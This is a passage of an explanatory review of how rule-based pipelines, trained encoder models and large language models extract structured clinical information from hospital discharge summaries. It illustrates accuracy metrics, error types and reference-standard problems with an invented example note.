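# Large language models for extracting clinical information from discharge summaries: accuracy, fabricated findings and comparison with earlier methods

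## Discharge summaries, extraction tasks and how accuracy is measured

A hospital doctor writes a discharge summary when a patient leaves. It records why the patient came in, what the staff found and did, and what should happen next, mostly in free text. Clinical information extraction turns statements in that text into structured values, such as a diagnosis marked yes or no, or a drug with its dose, that can be counted in a registry or research database. People have long done this by hand or with purpose-built software. More recently they have tried large language models (LLMs), which generate the extracted values as text in response to a prompt. To interpret an accuracy figure for any of these methods, one needs to know what the task was and what counted as a correct answer.

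### The document and its readers

The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, asks for six elements in a discharge summary: the reason for hospitalization, significant findings, procedures and treatments, the patient's condition at discharge, instructions for patient and family, and the attending physician's signature. The writer, often a trainee, decides how to word and arrange them. The usual reader is the patient's primary care physician, who may have no other account of the hospital stay. *Primary Care Physicians' Perspectives on High-Quality Discharge Summaries* (Chatterton, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier studies in which hospital and outpatient doctors communicated directly only 23–38% of the time. The 20 Californian physicians interviewed for the paper complained of long documents full of day-by-day detail, medicines stopped without explanation,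 and anticoagulants (drugs against blood clots) listed without saying how long to continue them.

Registries also use discharge summaries. In *Multilingual Evidence-Based Question-Answering for Stroke Discharge Summaries*, Lanz, Datseris and colleagues (2026) worked with a stroke registry for which clinicians read through each summary to answer 238 questions on a form. The 1,596 summaries in the study averaged more than 2,000 words. When a summary contained the answer to a question, about four words were enough to give it.

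Some of the length comes from copying. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined 104 million notes of every kind from one US health system and found that 50.1% of all text consisted of runs of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. Copied text also goes out of date. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) compared the copied passages in 173 daily notes from an intensive care unit with the orders, drug charts and test results, and found at least one error in 86% of the notes. Of the 521 errors, 58 were statements that were no longer true. These were progress notes, not discharge summaries, but writers of summaries draw on such notes. Chatterton's interviewees had seen inpatient orders such as "transfuse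 for hemoglobin less than seven" pasted into summaries meant for an outpatient clinic.

Layout and level of detail vary between writers. Frings, Rust and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosis decoded*, examined the diagnosis sections of 436 German discharge summaries and found that 51.8% listed only the diagnosis, while 37.2% added a brief account of its course. Abbreviations add to the difficulty, and doctors misread them too. *Auto-expansion software prompting reduces abbreviation use in electronic hospital discharge letters* cites an Australian study that found abbreviations in 99% of 802 discharge letters. It also cites a test of the six most common abbreviations in a Sydney hospital's letters, which up to 47% of general practitioners misread even in context.

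A discharge summary mixes past, present and planned events, sometimes within a sentence. Whether a line about a drug is history or an instruction may depend on a heading several sentences earlier. *Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Post-Discharge Clinical Action Extraction* (Dalmia, Mantravadi and Desikan, 2026) used a public set of annotated summaries in which only 1,771 of 15,591 test sentences (11.36%) contained something to be done after discharge.

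### The tasks, applied to one invented note

The note below is invented, and much shorter and tidier than a real one.

> Admitted with chest pain. No evidence of pulmonary embolism. Father had a myocardial infarction at 52. Metoprolol stopped for bradycardia. Discharged on apixaban.

A pulmonary embolism is a clot in the arteries of the lung, a myocardial infarction is a heart attack, and bradycardia is a heart rate that is too slow. Metoprolol is a drug that slows the heart, and apixaban is an anticoagulant.

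Entity recognition means finding the words that name something clinical and giving each a type. *Information Extraction from Clinical Notes* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) uses four types: problems, tests, drugs and other treatments. The invented note has four problems (chest pain, pulmonary embolism, myocardial infarction, bradycardia) and two drugs.

Relation extraction links these entities to their details, such as a drug to its dose or a problem to its severity. Many of the field's annotated notes come from i2b2 (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside), a US research programme that ran public competitions. According to *Design of an extensive information representation scheme for clinical narratives*, its 2009 task covered 1,243 discharge summaries and involved extracting each drug's dosage, mode, frequency, duration and reason. The invented note gives no dose for either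 drug, and its only link of this kind is between metoprolol and bradycardia, the reason for stopping it.

Assertion status is whether the writer presents a condition as present, absent, possible or past, or as belonging to someone else. *A context-blocks model for identifying clinical relationships in patient records* gives typical cases: chest pain that a patient "denied ever having" is absent, and coronary artery disease in a family history belongs to a relative. A keyword search of the invented note would return pulmonary embolism and myocardial infarction as diagnoses, although on this evidence the patient has neither. Annotation schemes differ in how finely they divide these categories. Guellil, Andres and colleagues (2026), in *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries*, add labels for conditions that a writer only implies and for events during the hospital stay, such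 as a fall on the ward.

Registries mostly need one answer per field for the whole document. The extractor works from a schema, which lists the fields and the values permitted for each, and must return a single value per field whether the summary mentions the condition several times or not at all.

Entity linking maps words in a note to a code in a standard terminology, so that "heart attack", "MI" and "myocardial infarction" all get the same code. For the *SNOMED CT entity linking challenge*, clinical annotators made 74,808 links from 272 discharge notes to 6,624 concepts in SNOMED CT, a large international terminology.

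A correct document-level extraction of the invented note looks like this:

| Field | Correct value | Supporting words |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for admission | Chest pain | "Admitted with chest pain" |
| Pulmonary embolism | No | "No evidence of pulmonary embolism" |
| Myocardial infarction (patient) | Not documented | None |
| Myocardial infarction (family) | Yes: father, at 52 | "Father had a myocardial infarction at 52" |
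| Bradycardia | Yes | "stopped for bradycardia" |
| Metoprolol | Stopped because of bradycardia; dose not documented | "Metoprolol stopped for bradycardia" |
| Apixaban | Taking at discharge; dose, reason and duration not documented | "Discharged on apixaban" |
| Atrial fibrillation | Not documented | None |
| Diabetes | Not documented | None |

### "No" and "not documented"

Neither pulmonary embolism nor diabetes is marked "yes" in that table, but for different reasons. Someone looked for an embolism and recorded that there was no sign of one. The note doesn't mention diabetes, so the patient may or may not have it.

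Discharge summaries leave out information often enough to affect extraction. *A retrospective analysis of discharge summaries from a tertiary care hospital* found that only 62% of one oncology unit's summaries included the component for stopped medicines. If an extractor records "no" for any condition a summary doesn't mention, every patient whose summary doesn't mention diabetes is recorded as not having it. A schema that permits only "yes" and "no" makes such errors unavoidable, since neither value is right when the condition isn't mentioned. Even when the schema includes a third option, human reviewers do not always agree on when to use it.

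Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, is the harder case because apixaban has more than one use. Atrial fibrillation is a common reason for prescribing it, so a doctor reading the note might well assume that diagnosis, but the drug also treats and prevents clots in the veins. The negative finding for pulmonary embolism makes that reason less likely, though the patient could still be taking apixaban for another, such as an earlier clot in the leg.

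An extractor may have to return either what the writer stated or what a competent reader would conclude. i2b2 asked for both in a 2008 competition on obesity and 15 related conditions. Two obesity specialists read each discharge summary and gave a "textual" judgment based strictly on the text, choosing between present, absent, questionable and unmentioned. They also gave an "intuitive" judgment, which drew on implicit information and had no "unmentioned" option. Atrial fibrillation in the invented note is unmentioned by the textual standard but could be present by the intuitive one, so the same output could be wrong under one set of rules and correct under the other.

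### Precision, recall and the other scores

Most comparisons start by sorting an extractor's output into three groups. True positives are returned items that match the reference standard, the human-made answers. False positives are returned items with no match there, and false negatives are reference items that the extractor missed. From these come three scores, which CLEF eHealth, another series of public competitions, defines in the usual way:

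- Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)
- Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a summary contains 10 true diagnoses and a model returns 11, of which 9 are correct. Precision is 9/11, or 0.82. Recall is 9/10, or 0.90. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.86.

Medical papers often report sensitivity and specificity instead. Sensitivity is the same as recall. Specificity is the share of actual negatives that the extractor labels negative, and it is meaningful only when there is a fixed set of negatives to count, as with a yes/no field. When a condition is rare, specificity can be high even if many of the flagged patients don't have it. For example, if 20 of 1,000 patients have pulmonary embolism and an extractor flags 18 of them plus 20 patients without it, sensitivity is 0.90, specificity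 is 0.98 and overall accuracy is 97.8%, but fewer than half of the flagged patients (18 of 38) have the condition.

Empty fields can also inflate a score. In the stroke data of Lanz and colleagues, 115,203 of 181,204 form answers had no supporting text in the summary because clinicians had entered a default or inferred the answer from other context. The scoring rule for finding evidence gives full marks for correctly returning nothing, so a program that never returned any evidence would score about 64% over the whole dataset. The researchers' own system filled in the form with 88% accuracy overall, with 77% on patient-specific questions and 95% on default or unverifiable ones. The 77% figure is the more useful measure of how well the system extracts information from the summaries.

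Scores also depend on how closely an extracted entity must match the reference. Under exact matching, as Hu and colleagues apply it, the entity's type and both boundaries must agree with the reference. Relaxed matching requires the right type and some overlap in the text. If the reference has "pulmonary embolism" and the extractor returns "embolism" with the right type, the answer is correct only under relaxed matching.

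The required output format can matter even more for LLMs. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to mark clinical terms in discharge summaries by character position, and its F1 was 0.16. When the model was allowed to quote each term and specify which occurrence it was, F1 rose to 0.55. LLMs count characters badly, so much of the lower score probably reflects counting errors rather than a failure to recognize the terms.

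A micro-average pools every item, so common conditions dominate, while a macro-average scores each category separately and gives all categories equal weight. The two can differ widely. Born and colleagues found that 10.89% of all the codes returned by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did not exist in the terminology. The figure rose to 24.94% when they counted each distinct code once, which they call the macro-average.

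Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two people, or between a person and a program, after allowing for chance:

- Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between reviewers beyond what chance would produce, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. If two reviewers each mark diabetes in 10 of 100 notes, and both mark 5 of the same notes, they agree on 90 notes. Two people who each marked 10 notes at random would agree on 82 on average, so kappa is (90 − 82)/(100 − 82), or 0.44.

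Agreement between the i2b2 specialists on textual judgments ranged from a kappa of 0.71 for hypertriglyceridemia (high levels of certain blood fats) to 0.94 for peripheral vascular disease. Kappa was lower on intuitive judgments for 13 of the 16 conditions, and for venous insufficiency it fell from 0.79 to 0.44. Two experts reading the same page often draw different conclusions from what the writer left implicit, so it seems sensible to score stated and inferred findings separately.

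### Four kinds of error inside one F1

Four different mistakes lower F1, and the invented note has room for all of them.

A fabricated finding, often called a hallucination, is a value that nothing in the note supports, such as type 2 diabetes. An unsupported inference is a value the model deduced but the note doesn't state, such as atrial fibrillation deduced from a mention of apixaban. It may still be true of the patient. A wrong assertion status is an error about whether a condition in the note is present or whose it is, such as listing a pulmonary embolism as present when the note doesn't say the patient has one, or attributing the father's heart attack to the patient. An omission is a fact stated in the note that the extractor failed to return, such as bradycardia.

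It is not always clear whether a detail is fabricated or inferred. If a model returns "apixaban 5 mg twice daily" when the note gives no dose, one reviewer might call that usual dose fabricated and another might call it inferred. For codes, Born and colleagues also distinguish a real code for the wrong concept from a code that does not exist. Software can catch a nonexistent code by looking it up, but this check misses a real code for the wrong concept.

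The model that returned 11 diagnoses, 9 of them correct, has an F1 of 0.86 whether its two false positives are invented diseases, reasonable guesses about the patient, or conditions that the doctors had ruled out. A model that returns 10 diagnoses, 9 of them correct, from a summary containing 11 also has an F1 of 0.86, although it has added one wrong diagnosis and missed two, because the formula gives false positives and false negatives the same weight.

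Some extraction errors are easier than others for a person checking the output to catch. An invented disease is fairly easy to catch because searching the note for it turns up nothing. A wrong assertion status is harder, since a hurried reviewer who searches for "pulmonary embolism" will find the phrase and may move on. When the model omits a finding, the output has no entry for the reviewer to check.

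Wrong assertion status is also the error scored least consistently. If the task is only to find mentions, returning "pulmonary embolism" counts as correct whatever its status. If status is part of the answer, the same output can count as two errors, a false "present" and a missed "absent". Guellil and colleagues scored one encoder model (a neural network trained on labelled notes to tag words) both ways on the same corpus. Its F1 was 0.883 for finding mentions of geriatric syndromes and 0.692 when it also had to get their context right.

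### Errors in the reference standard

Every score above is measured against human answers, which are themselves imperfect. In the stroke dataset of Lanz and colleagues, only one clinician annotated each report because doctors' time was scarce. As a check, two annotators independently annotated ten reports. They agreed on 92.1% of the 443 questions both had answered, but for another 139, only one of them considered the question relevant. When doctors differ this much, a gap of two or three points between systems on such data is hard to interpret.

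Some disagreements between models and annotators come from labelling conventions. Dalmia and colleagues traced many apparent model failures to labelling rules that the models had no access to, particularly where a follow-up action was implied. Other disagreements come from annotators' oversights. In a small manual check, Hu and colleagues estimated an annotation error rate of 7.5% and found that models had identified entities the annotators missed. Scoring counts these correct extractions as false positives, so measured precision is too low, and a careless count of fabricated findings would include them.

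Who made the reference standard also matters. Born and colleagues, who work for a clinical software company, found inconsistent labels in the SNOMED CT challenge data and re-annotated the notes with their company's own engine, using a small LLM to filter out bad labels. They acknowledge that this favours their product in any accuracy comparison. It affects their count of nonexistent codes less, because that count depends on the terminology, not the annotators.

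Even a flawless standard would record only what the note says, which may not be true of the patient. One of the copied passages that Grattan and colleagues checked included the line "No new imaging", carried forward from two days earlier, although the patient had had two imaging studies in the previous 24 hours. An extractor that returned "no new imaging" from that note would be scored as correct.

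## Rule-based pipelines and trained neural models

Before LLMs, researchers extracted data from clinical notes mainly with pipelines of dictionaries and hand-written rules, or with neural models trained on notes that people had labelled. Both methods are still in use, often as baselines in tests of LLMs.

### The note in a rule-based pipeline

The Mayo Clinic released cTAKES (clinical Text Analysis and Knowledge Extraction System) as open-source software in 2010. It combines small statistical models, which split text into sentences and tag parts of speech, with a dictionary that finds the clinical terms and rules that assign their status. *The Evaluation of a Clinical Decision Support Tool Using Natural Language Processing* (Joyce, Markossian and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps in version 4.0.

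The software first splits the note into sentences and tokens, which are mostly single words and punctuation marks. Titles such as "Dr." and numbered lists can cause errors here because a full stop doesn't always end a sentence. The invented note splits cleanly into five sentences. The software then labels each token as a noun, verb or other part of speech and groups tokens into candidate phrases such as "chest pain".

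Next, cTAKES looks up the phrases in a dictionary drawn from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS). The US National Library of Medicine maintains the UMLS, which combines names from many medical terminologies and gives each concept one identifier. Joyce and colleagues give the example of "heroin use" and "history of heroin use", which have different identifiers. When a short term sits inside a longer one, users can set cTAKES to keep only the more specific match. *Natural language processing for automated annotation of medication mentions in primary care* used that setting, which keeps "colon cancer" and drops "colon" and "cancer".

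MetaMap, the National Library of Medicine's own program, does the same job with more elaborate matching. It generates variants of each word in a phrase, collects the UMLS terms that match any of them, and scores each candidate from 0 to 1,000. Aronson and Lang (2010), in *An overview of MetaMap*, describe four measures, two of which count double:

- Score = 1,000 × (centrality + variation + 2 × coverage + 2 × cohesiveness) / 6

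Centrality is 1 if the candidate matches the main word of the phrase and 0 if not. Variation measures how closely the matched words resemble the dictionary's forms. Coverage measures how much of the phrase the candidate matches, and cohesiveness is higher when the matching words are next to each other. For "obstructive sleep apnea", MetaMap found 11 candidates, and the full term scored 1,000.

In the invented note, either program should find chest pain, pulmonary embolism, myocardial infarction, bradycardia, metoprolol and apixaban. At this stage, the output lists all six the same way, so it doesn't distinguish the chest pain the patient had from the embolism the doctors found no sign of.

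### Rules for negation and family history

cTAKES identifies negated findings with NegEx, an algorithm designed to be easy to add to other software and described in *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries* (Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues, 2001). NegEx has a list of trigger phrases, such as "no", "denies" and "without", and marks a finding as negated if a trigger comes before it with at most five tokens in between. A few triggers, such as "unlikely", instead negate a finding that comes before them. NegEx skips a separate list of phrases that contain a negative word but don't deny the finding, such as "gram negative" (a class of bacteria) and "not rule out".

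"No evidence of pulmonary embolism" fits the first pattern exactly, so NegEx marks the embolism as negated.

Chapman, Chu and Dowling (2007), in *ConText*, extended the negation method NegEx to past events, hypothetical events and other people's conditions, such as a father's heart attack. By default, ConText treats every condition as present, recent and the patient's own. A trigger term changes one of these defaults. "Father", for example, assigns the condition to someone other than the patient. The change applies until a termination term or the end of the sentence. In "Mother has CHF and patient presents with chest pain", "patient" is a termination term, so the congestive heart failure (CHF) is the mother's and the chest pain is the patient's.

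With these rules, the pipeline gets all four problems in the invented note right. It also finds metoprolol, but the drug looks current because none of the steps above accounts for "stopped". The steps also don't connect metoprolol to bradycardia. *Automated SNOMED CT concept and attribute relationship detection through a web-based implementation* added its own software to cTAKES partly because cTAKES did not detect attributes that modify a concept, such as "recurrent" for a lung cancer.

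Small changes of wording can also undo the correct answers:

| Original wording | New wording | Likely output |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence of pulmonary embolism | Scan unremarkable for pulmonary embolism | Pulmonary embolism, present |
| Father had a myocardial infarction | Dad had a myocardial infarction | Myocardial infarction in the patient, if "dad" is not on the trigger list |
| Stopped for bradycardia | Stopped because heart rate was in the 40s | No bradycardia |
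| Discharged on apixaban | Discharged on apixiban | No apixaban |

The 2001 test of NegEx included a sentence much like the first example, describing a chest X-ray as "unremarkable for pneumonia", and the algorithm missed the negation. The third example fails because the dictionary contains names of conditions but not every description of them. The last is a misspelling, which cTAKES's dictionary lookup does not match.

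In that test, three physicians judged 1,235 mentions of findings and diseases in 1,000 sentences from discharge summaries. NegEx caught 77.8% of the findings that the physicians considered absent, and 84.5% of the findings it marked as absent were correct. An older program that negated everything between a trigger and the end of the sentence caught more (88.3%), but only 68.4% of the findings it marked as absent were correct. The researchers had picked half of the sentences because they contained a trigger or a similar phrase, so the figures depend partly on that mix.

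Three triggers, "no", "without" and "no evidence of", produced 82% of the correct negations, which explains why such a short list can work so well. Rarer triggers were less reliable. "Not" was right only 58% of the time, because it also appears in sentences like "This is not the source of the infection", which don't deny the infection. The five-token limit also caused errors in long lists. If a doctor wrote "no" before eight symptoms, the last few might be recorded as present.

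ConText did better on negation, with precision and recall both at 97.0%, but its task was easier. The test covered 55 conditions in 90 emergency department reports, and other software had already resolved some of the negations. For conditions that had begun at least 14 days before the visit, recall was only 67.4%. Only eight of the 1,620 mentions were about someone other than the patient. ConText found four of them, but eight is too few to tell how reliably it handles family history.

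### The note in an encoder model

An encoder model learns from examples instead of following a list of triggers. The best-known family began with BERT, which Google published in 2018. Developers first train such a model on large amounts of unlabelled text by hiding some words and adjusting the model until it predicts them well. The trained model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the words on both sides. "Depression" therefore gets a different vector in "history of depression" than in "ST depression", a change on a heart tracing.

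People then label a set of notes for the task at hand. Annotators mark each problem, test or drug, and software converts their marks into one tag per token. In the common BIO scheme, B marks the beginning of an entity, I a token inside it, and O a token outside any entity:

| No | evidence | of | pulmonary | embolism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | O | O | B-problem | I-problem |

Hu and colleagues used four entity types, so there are nine possible tags: a B and an I for each type, plus O. The network's final layer scores every tag for each token, and training adjusts the network until the annotators' tags tend to score highest.

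Choosing the best tag for each token separately can produce impossible sequences, such as an I-problem straight after an O. Some systems prevent this with a conditional random field (CRF), an extra layer that scores the whole sequence:

- Sequence score = sum of the tag scores for each token + sum of the transition scores between neighbouring tags

Suppose "pulmonary" scores 2.0 for O and 1.8 for B-problem, while "embolism" scores 3.0 for I-problem. Picking the best tag for each word separately gives O and I-problem, which leaves an entity with no beginning. If the CRF has learned a transition score of −10 from O to I-problem and 0 from B-problem to I-problem, that sequence scores −5.0, while B-problem followed by I-problem scores 4.8. The CRF layer therefore outputs the second sequence, which extracts the whole phrase "pulmonary embolism".

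The tagger finds the embolism but does not determine whether the patient had it. Developers usually train a second classifier for that. It takes the sentence with the entity marked and returns a status such as present, absent or belonging to someone else. *Negation detection in Dutch clinical texts*, for example, trained a Dutch model of the BERT family to detect negation and tested it against a Dutch version of ConText. A classifier of this kind can interpret "unremarkable for pulmonary embolism" correctly without a rule for the phrase, provided its training data included enough similar sentences.

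Extracting relations requires another classifier, which takes two entities and labels any link between them. The invented note has two drugs and four problems, which makes eight drug–problem pairs to check, and only metoprolol and bradycardia have a stated link. "For" after a drug name usually introduces the reason for giving it, so a classifier trained mostly on such sentences might reverse the note's meaning by recording bradycardia as the condition metoprolol was treating.

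When a rule-based pipeline doesn't recognise the word "dad", a programmer can add it to a list. Correcting an encoder model generally requires labelling more examples and retraining it, and the new version may still get some old cases wrong.

Long documents are also a problem. The original BERT accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, and it breaks unfamiliar words, including many drug names, into several tokens. The stroke summaries that Lanz and colleagues used averaged more than 2,000 words, so one of average length would have to be split into at least four pieces, and probably more. If the heading "Family history" falls at the end of one piece and "myocardial infarction" at the start of the next, the status classifier cannot connect them. Overlapping the pieces helps when the heading is close to the finding. Later encoder models accept several thousand tokens. Joyce and colleagues avoided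 the limit by converting the notes into UMLS codes with cTAKES and passing the codes to an older type of neural network that had no fixed maximum length.

### Early results on discharge summaries

HITEx (Health Information Text Extraction) is a pipeline that researchers at Boston hospitals built as part of i2b2. *Extracting principal diagnosis, co-morbidity and smoking status for asthma research* (Zeng, Goryachev and colleagues, 2006) compared its output with an asthma expert's reading of 150 summaries. HITEx used a version of NegEx to detect negation and a list of more than 1,000 section headings to tell principal diagnoses from secondary ones. It used a trained classifier for smoking status, so it too combined rules with a trained model.

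HITEx was 82% accurate for the principal diagnosis, 87% for comorbidities (other conditions the patient had) and 90% for smoking status, excluding cases that the expert had marked "insufficient data". The first two figures cover only asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Counting the excluded cases as "yes" lowers accuracy to 73% for principal diagnosis and 77% for comorbidities, while counting them as "no" gives 80% and 85%.

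Accuracy was a poor measure of performance on comorbidities, because most patients did not have the condition in question as a comorbidity. The hospitals' billing codes were 83% accurate, four points below HITEx, but they identified only 15% of the comorbidities that the expert found, compared with 70% for HITEx.

Some of the disagreements arose because the expert inferred facts that the summary did not state. In one case, the expert recorded a five-year-old as a non-smoker because of the child's age, although the summary did not mention smoking. Zeng and colleagues deliberately designed HITEx not to make such inferences. It would not infer HIV from a prescription for the antiviral drug AZT, and by the same policy it would not infer atrial fibrillation from a prescription for apixaban.

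In *Comparison of MetaMap and cTAKES for entity extraction in clinical notes*, Reátegui and Ratté (2018) tested the two tools on 412 discharge summaries from the i2b2 obesity competition, using its strict "textual" labels for 14 conditions. Searching for a single UMLS concept per condition gave an average F1 of 0.82 for MetaMap and 0.84 for cTAKES. Grouping related concepts, such as counting both main types of diabetes as diabetes, raised the averages to 0.88 and 0.89.

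The researchers chose the groups after seeing which conditions had scored badly, then tested the groups on the same records, so the higher figures are probably too high. Grouping could also add false positives. For venous insufficiency, cTAKES's recall rose from 0.29 to 1.00 when the search included a related syndrome, but its precision fell from 1.00 to 0.70.

MetaMap and cTAKES both counted "ST depression", an ECG finding, as a mental illness, and about 30% of the patients they flagged with depression did not have it according to the specialists. MetaMap also missed the abbreviation "CAD" (coronary artery disease), and cTAKES missed "OA" (osteoarthritis). Average precision was still 0.89, which is surprising because the researchers used no step to detect negation and searched the family history sections too. This is probably because these patients' notes mention long-term conditions that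 often accompany obesity mostly when the patients have them. The result would be a poor guide to precision for pulmonary embolism, which doctors often mention to rule it out.

MetaMap did much worse on the 2010 i2b2 dataset. *Clinical Concept Extraction with Lexical Semantics to Support Automatic Annotation* (Abbas, Afzal and colleagues, 2021) cites a test in which its precision was 47.3% and its recall 36%, for an F1 of about 0.41. The 2010 task required the program to mark each phrase and give it the right type, whereas the obesity task only required it to determine whether a condition was present in a document. MetaMap's phrase boundaries did not match the annotators'.

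### The i2b2 and n2c2 competitions

The i2b2 competitions, and their successor n2c2 (National NLP Clinical Challenges), gave every team the same notes and scored them by the same rules. Three of them, based wholly or mostly on discharge summaries, show how far the trained models had come before LLMs:

| Competition | Task | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| i2b2 2009 | Drugs with their dose, mode, frequency, duration and reason | 0.857 |
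| i2b2 2010 | Finding problems, tests and treatments, exact matching | 0.852 |
| i2b2 2010 | Assertion status, with the problems already marked | 0.936 |
| i2b2 2010 | Relations, with the entities already marked | 0.737 |
| n2c2 2018 | Finding drugs, their details and side effects, relaxed matching | 0.942 |
| n2c2 2018 | Linking them, with the entities already marked | 0.963 |
| n2c2 2018 | Finding and linking them | 0.891 |

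Nearly all the best systems in 2010 used machine learning, though BERT did not yet exist. The scores for 2010 and 2018 aren't directly comparable, because the 2018 task dealt mainly with drugs and used a more lenient matching rule.

The last two rows show how errors build up from one step to the next. The best system linked entities almost perfectly when the organizers supplied the correct ones. The best score was seven points lower when systems had to find the entities themselves, because a relation classifier can't link a side effect that the tagger has missed. In a hospital nobody marks the entities first, so 0.891 is the more realistic figure.

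### The cost of rules and labels

Rule-based pipelines and trained models both need a lot of expert work before they produce anything. For *Meniscus Tear Morphology and Patient Demographics as Predictors of Treatment*, a study of knee injuries, researchers collected the terms radiologists used for tears in 1,000 MRI reports and added them to cTAKES. A trained model needs labelled notes instead. Privacy rules limit who may see the notes, and labelling them takes medical knowledge, so researchers can't simply crowdsource the labelling.

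Wang, Sohn and colleagues (2019), in *A clinical text classification paradigm using weak supervision and deep representation*, tried to reduce manual labelling by using rules. They wrote a short list of patterns for smoking, such as "smoked" and "denies smoking", and used it to label 31,861 Mayo Clinic notes automatically. A neural network trained on those labels reached an F1 of 0.92 on 475 notes that an expert had labelled by hand. The method worked less well when there were more than two categories.

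This work may not carry over to another hospital. Zeng and colleagues found that individual units had their own style of discharge summary even within one group of Boston hospitals, and at the time they knew of few systems that an unrelated institution had adopted. A list of headings from one hospital can miss those used at another, and a model trained on one hospital's abbreviations may not recognize a different set. A published score is therefore weak evidence of how well a system will work at another hospital until someone has tested it on that hospital's notes.

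### Tracing a value back to the note

A dictionary or a tagger returns each finding with its position in the text, so a reviewer can go straight to the words "pulmonary embolism" and check the label. Because both methods only mark words that are in the note, neither can return "apixaban 5 mg twice daily" from a note that gives no dose. Their typical errors are omissions and wrong labels, including wrong assertion status.

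That protection covers only the steps that mark words. Wang and colleagues' smoking rules recorded a patient as a non-smoker whenever they found no information about smoking in the note, so simple rules alone produced a value with no supporting text. Classifiers that give one answer for a whole document have a similar weakness, since they don't necessarily show which sentence led to it.

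## How a large language model extracts, and how it comes to invent a finding

An LLM receives the note with a request and writes an answer, rather than marking words in the note as a tagger does. Software then turns the answer into data.

### One extraction from start to finish

The request, or prompt, usually contains instructions, a schema and the text of the note. A short one for the invented note could look like this:

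```
Extract the fields below from the discharge summary.
Use only what the summary states. If it does not mention
a field, answer "not_documented". Return only JSON.
```

pulmonary_embolism: yes, no or not_documented
myocardial_infarction (patient only): yes, no or not_documented
bradycardia: yes, no or not_documented
atrial_fibrillation: yes, no or not_documented
metoprolol: taking, stopped or not_documented
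apixaban_dose: text, or null if not documented

Discharge summary:
Admitted with chest pain. No evidence of pulmonary embolism.
Father had a myocardial infarction at 52. Metoprolol stopped
for bradycardia. Discharged on apixaban.
```

JSON is a plain-text format that pairs field names with values. The output below is made up, like the note, and contains two errors:

```
{
  "pulmonary_embolism": "no",
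  "myocardial_infarction": "not_documented",
  "bradycardia": "yes",
  "atrial_fibrillation": "yes",
  "metoprolol": "stopped",
  "apixaban_dose": "5 mg twice daily"
}
```

The model produces its output one token at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and software converts the scores to probabilities and picks a token. The software may always pick the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random according to the probabilities. The new token is added to the text, and the process repeats. Each choice therefore depends on the prompt and on everything the model has written so far. In ordinary generation, the model can't change a value once it has written it.

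The order of the fields can matter for this reason. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Structured outputs*, the model fills in fields in the order the schema lists them. A developer can ask for a supporting quotation before each value, so that the quoted words are already in the text when the model chooses the value. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, used a prompt of this kind on discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of US hospital records. Two other prompts had the same schema, which included 17 fields with the values yes, no and not documented. One described the task in continuous prose, and the other asked a separate question about each field.

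When the model has finished, a program called a parser converts the text into data. The parser fails if, for example, a quotation mark is missing. A validator, often using the Python library Pydantic, then checks the data against the schema. Murin's validator checked that each value had the right type and came from the permitted list, and that the main reason for admission also appeared in the full list of reasons. Murin excluded records that failed these checks.

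Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026), in *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, had the model try again when its output failed. They also added clinical checks, such as flagging an organ system marked "normal" with abnormal findings listed under it.

The made-up output above would pass every check on format, because the schema permits "Yes" for atrial fibrillation and accepts "5 mg twice daily" as text. The validator checks the output only against the schema, not against the note. Schwethelm and colleagues found real errors of this sort. One summary listed a single dose of furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid, but the extraction recorded it in valid JSON as once a day with no end date.

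### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents format errors during generation. Before the model picks each token, software blocks any token that could not lead to output that fits the schema. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning* gives a simple example.

In the example from that 2025 paper, the model has just written an opening brace. The next token can only be a closing brace or a quotation mark that starts a field name. The software sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero.

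Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, illustrate the benefit with a request for a city, a number of days and a temperature unit. The unconstrained output lacks quotation marks around the field names and has a stray comma at the end, while the constrained output presents the same content as valid JSON.

Blocking some tokens raises the probabilities of the others:

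- New probability = old probability / sum of the old probabilities of all permitted tokens

Suppose the schema permits only "yes" and "no" for atrial fibrillation and, for simplicity, that each answer is one token. The model gives "not_documented" a probability of 0.60, "yes" 0.25, "no" 0.10 and everything else 0.05. The probabilities of the permitted answers add up to 0.35, so "yes" rises to 0.25/0.35, or 0.71, and "no" to 0.29. The most probable answer, "not_documented", was correct, but greedy decoding now returns "yes", a diagnosis that the note doesn't contain.

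A constraint also can't supply a value the model lacks, because it only removes tokens (Ahn, Son and Yu, 2026, *STAGE*). In that paper's test on reports generated from spreadsheets, the constraint made a small model's output fit the schema more often but slightly lowered the share of correct values.

### Choices in building an extractor

The prompt above is zero-shot because it gives instructions without worked examples, which a few-shot prompt would include. *End-to-End Pipeline Integrating Local Small Language Models and Machine Learning*, a study of stroke patients, used three examples and deliberately left out much of the variety found in real notes, because a few examples could not cover it.

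Fine-tuning adjusts the model itself. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (Han, Yagahara and colleagues, 2026) trained LLMs on 1,672 sentences from case reports, each paired with the correct JSON list. This requires labelling work, as training an encoder model does.

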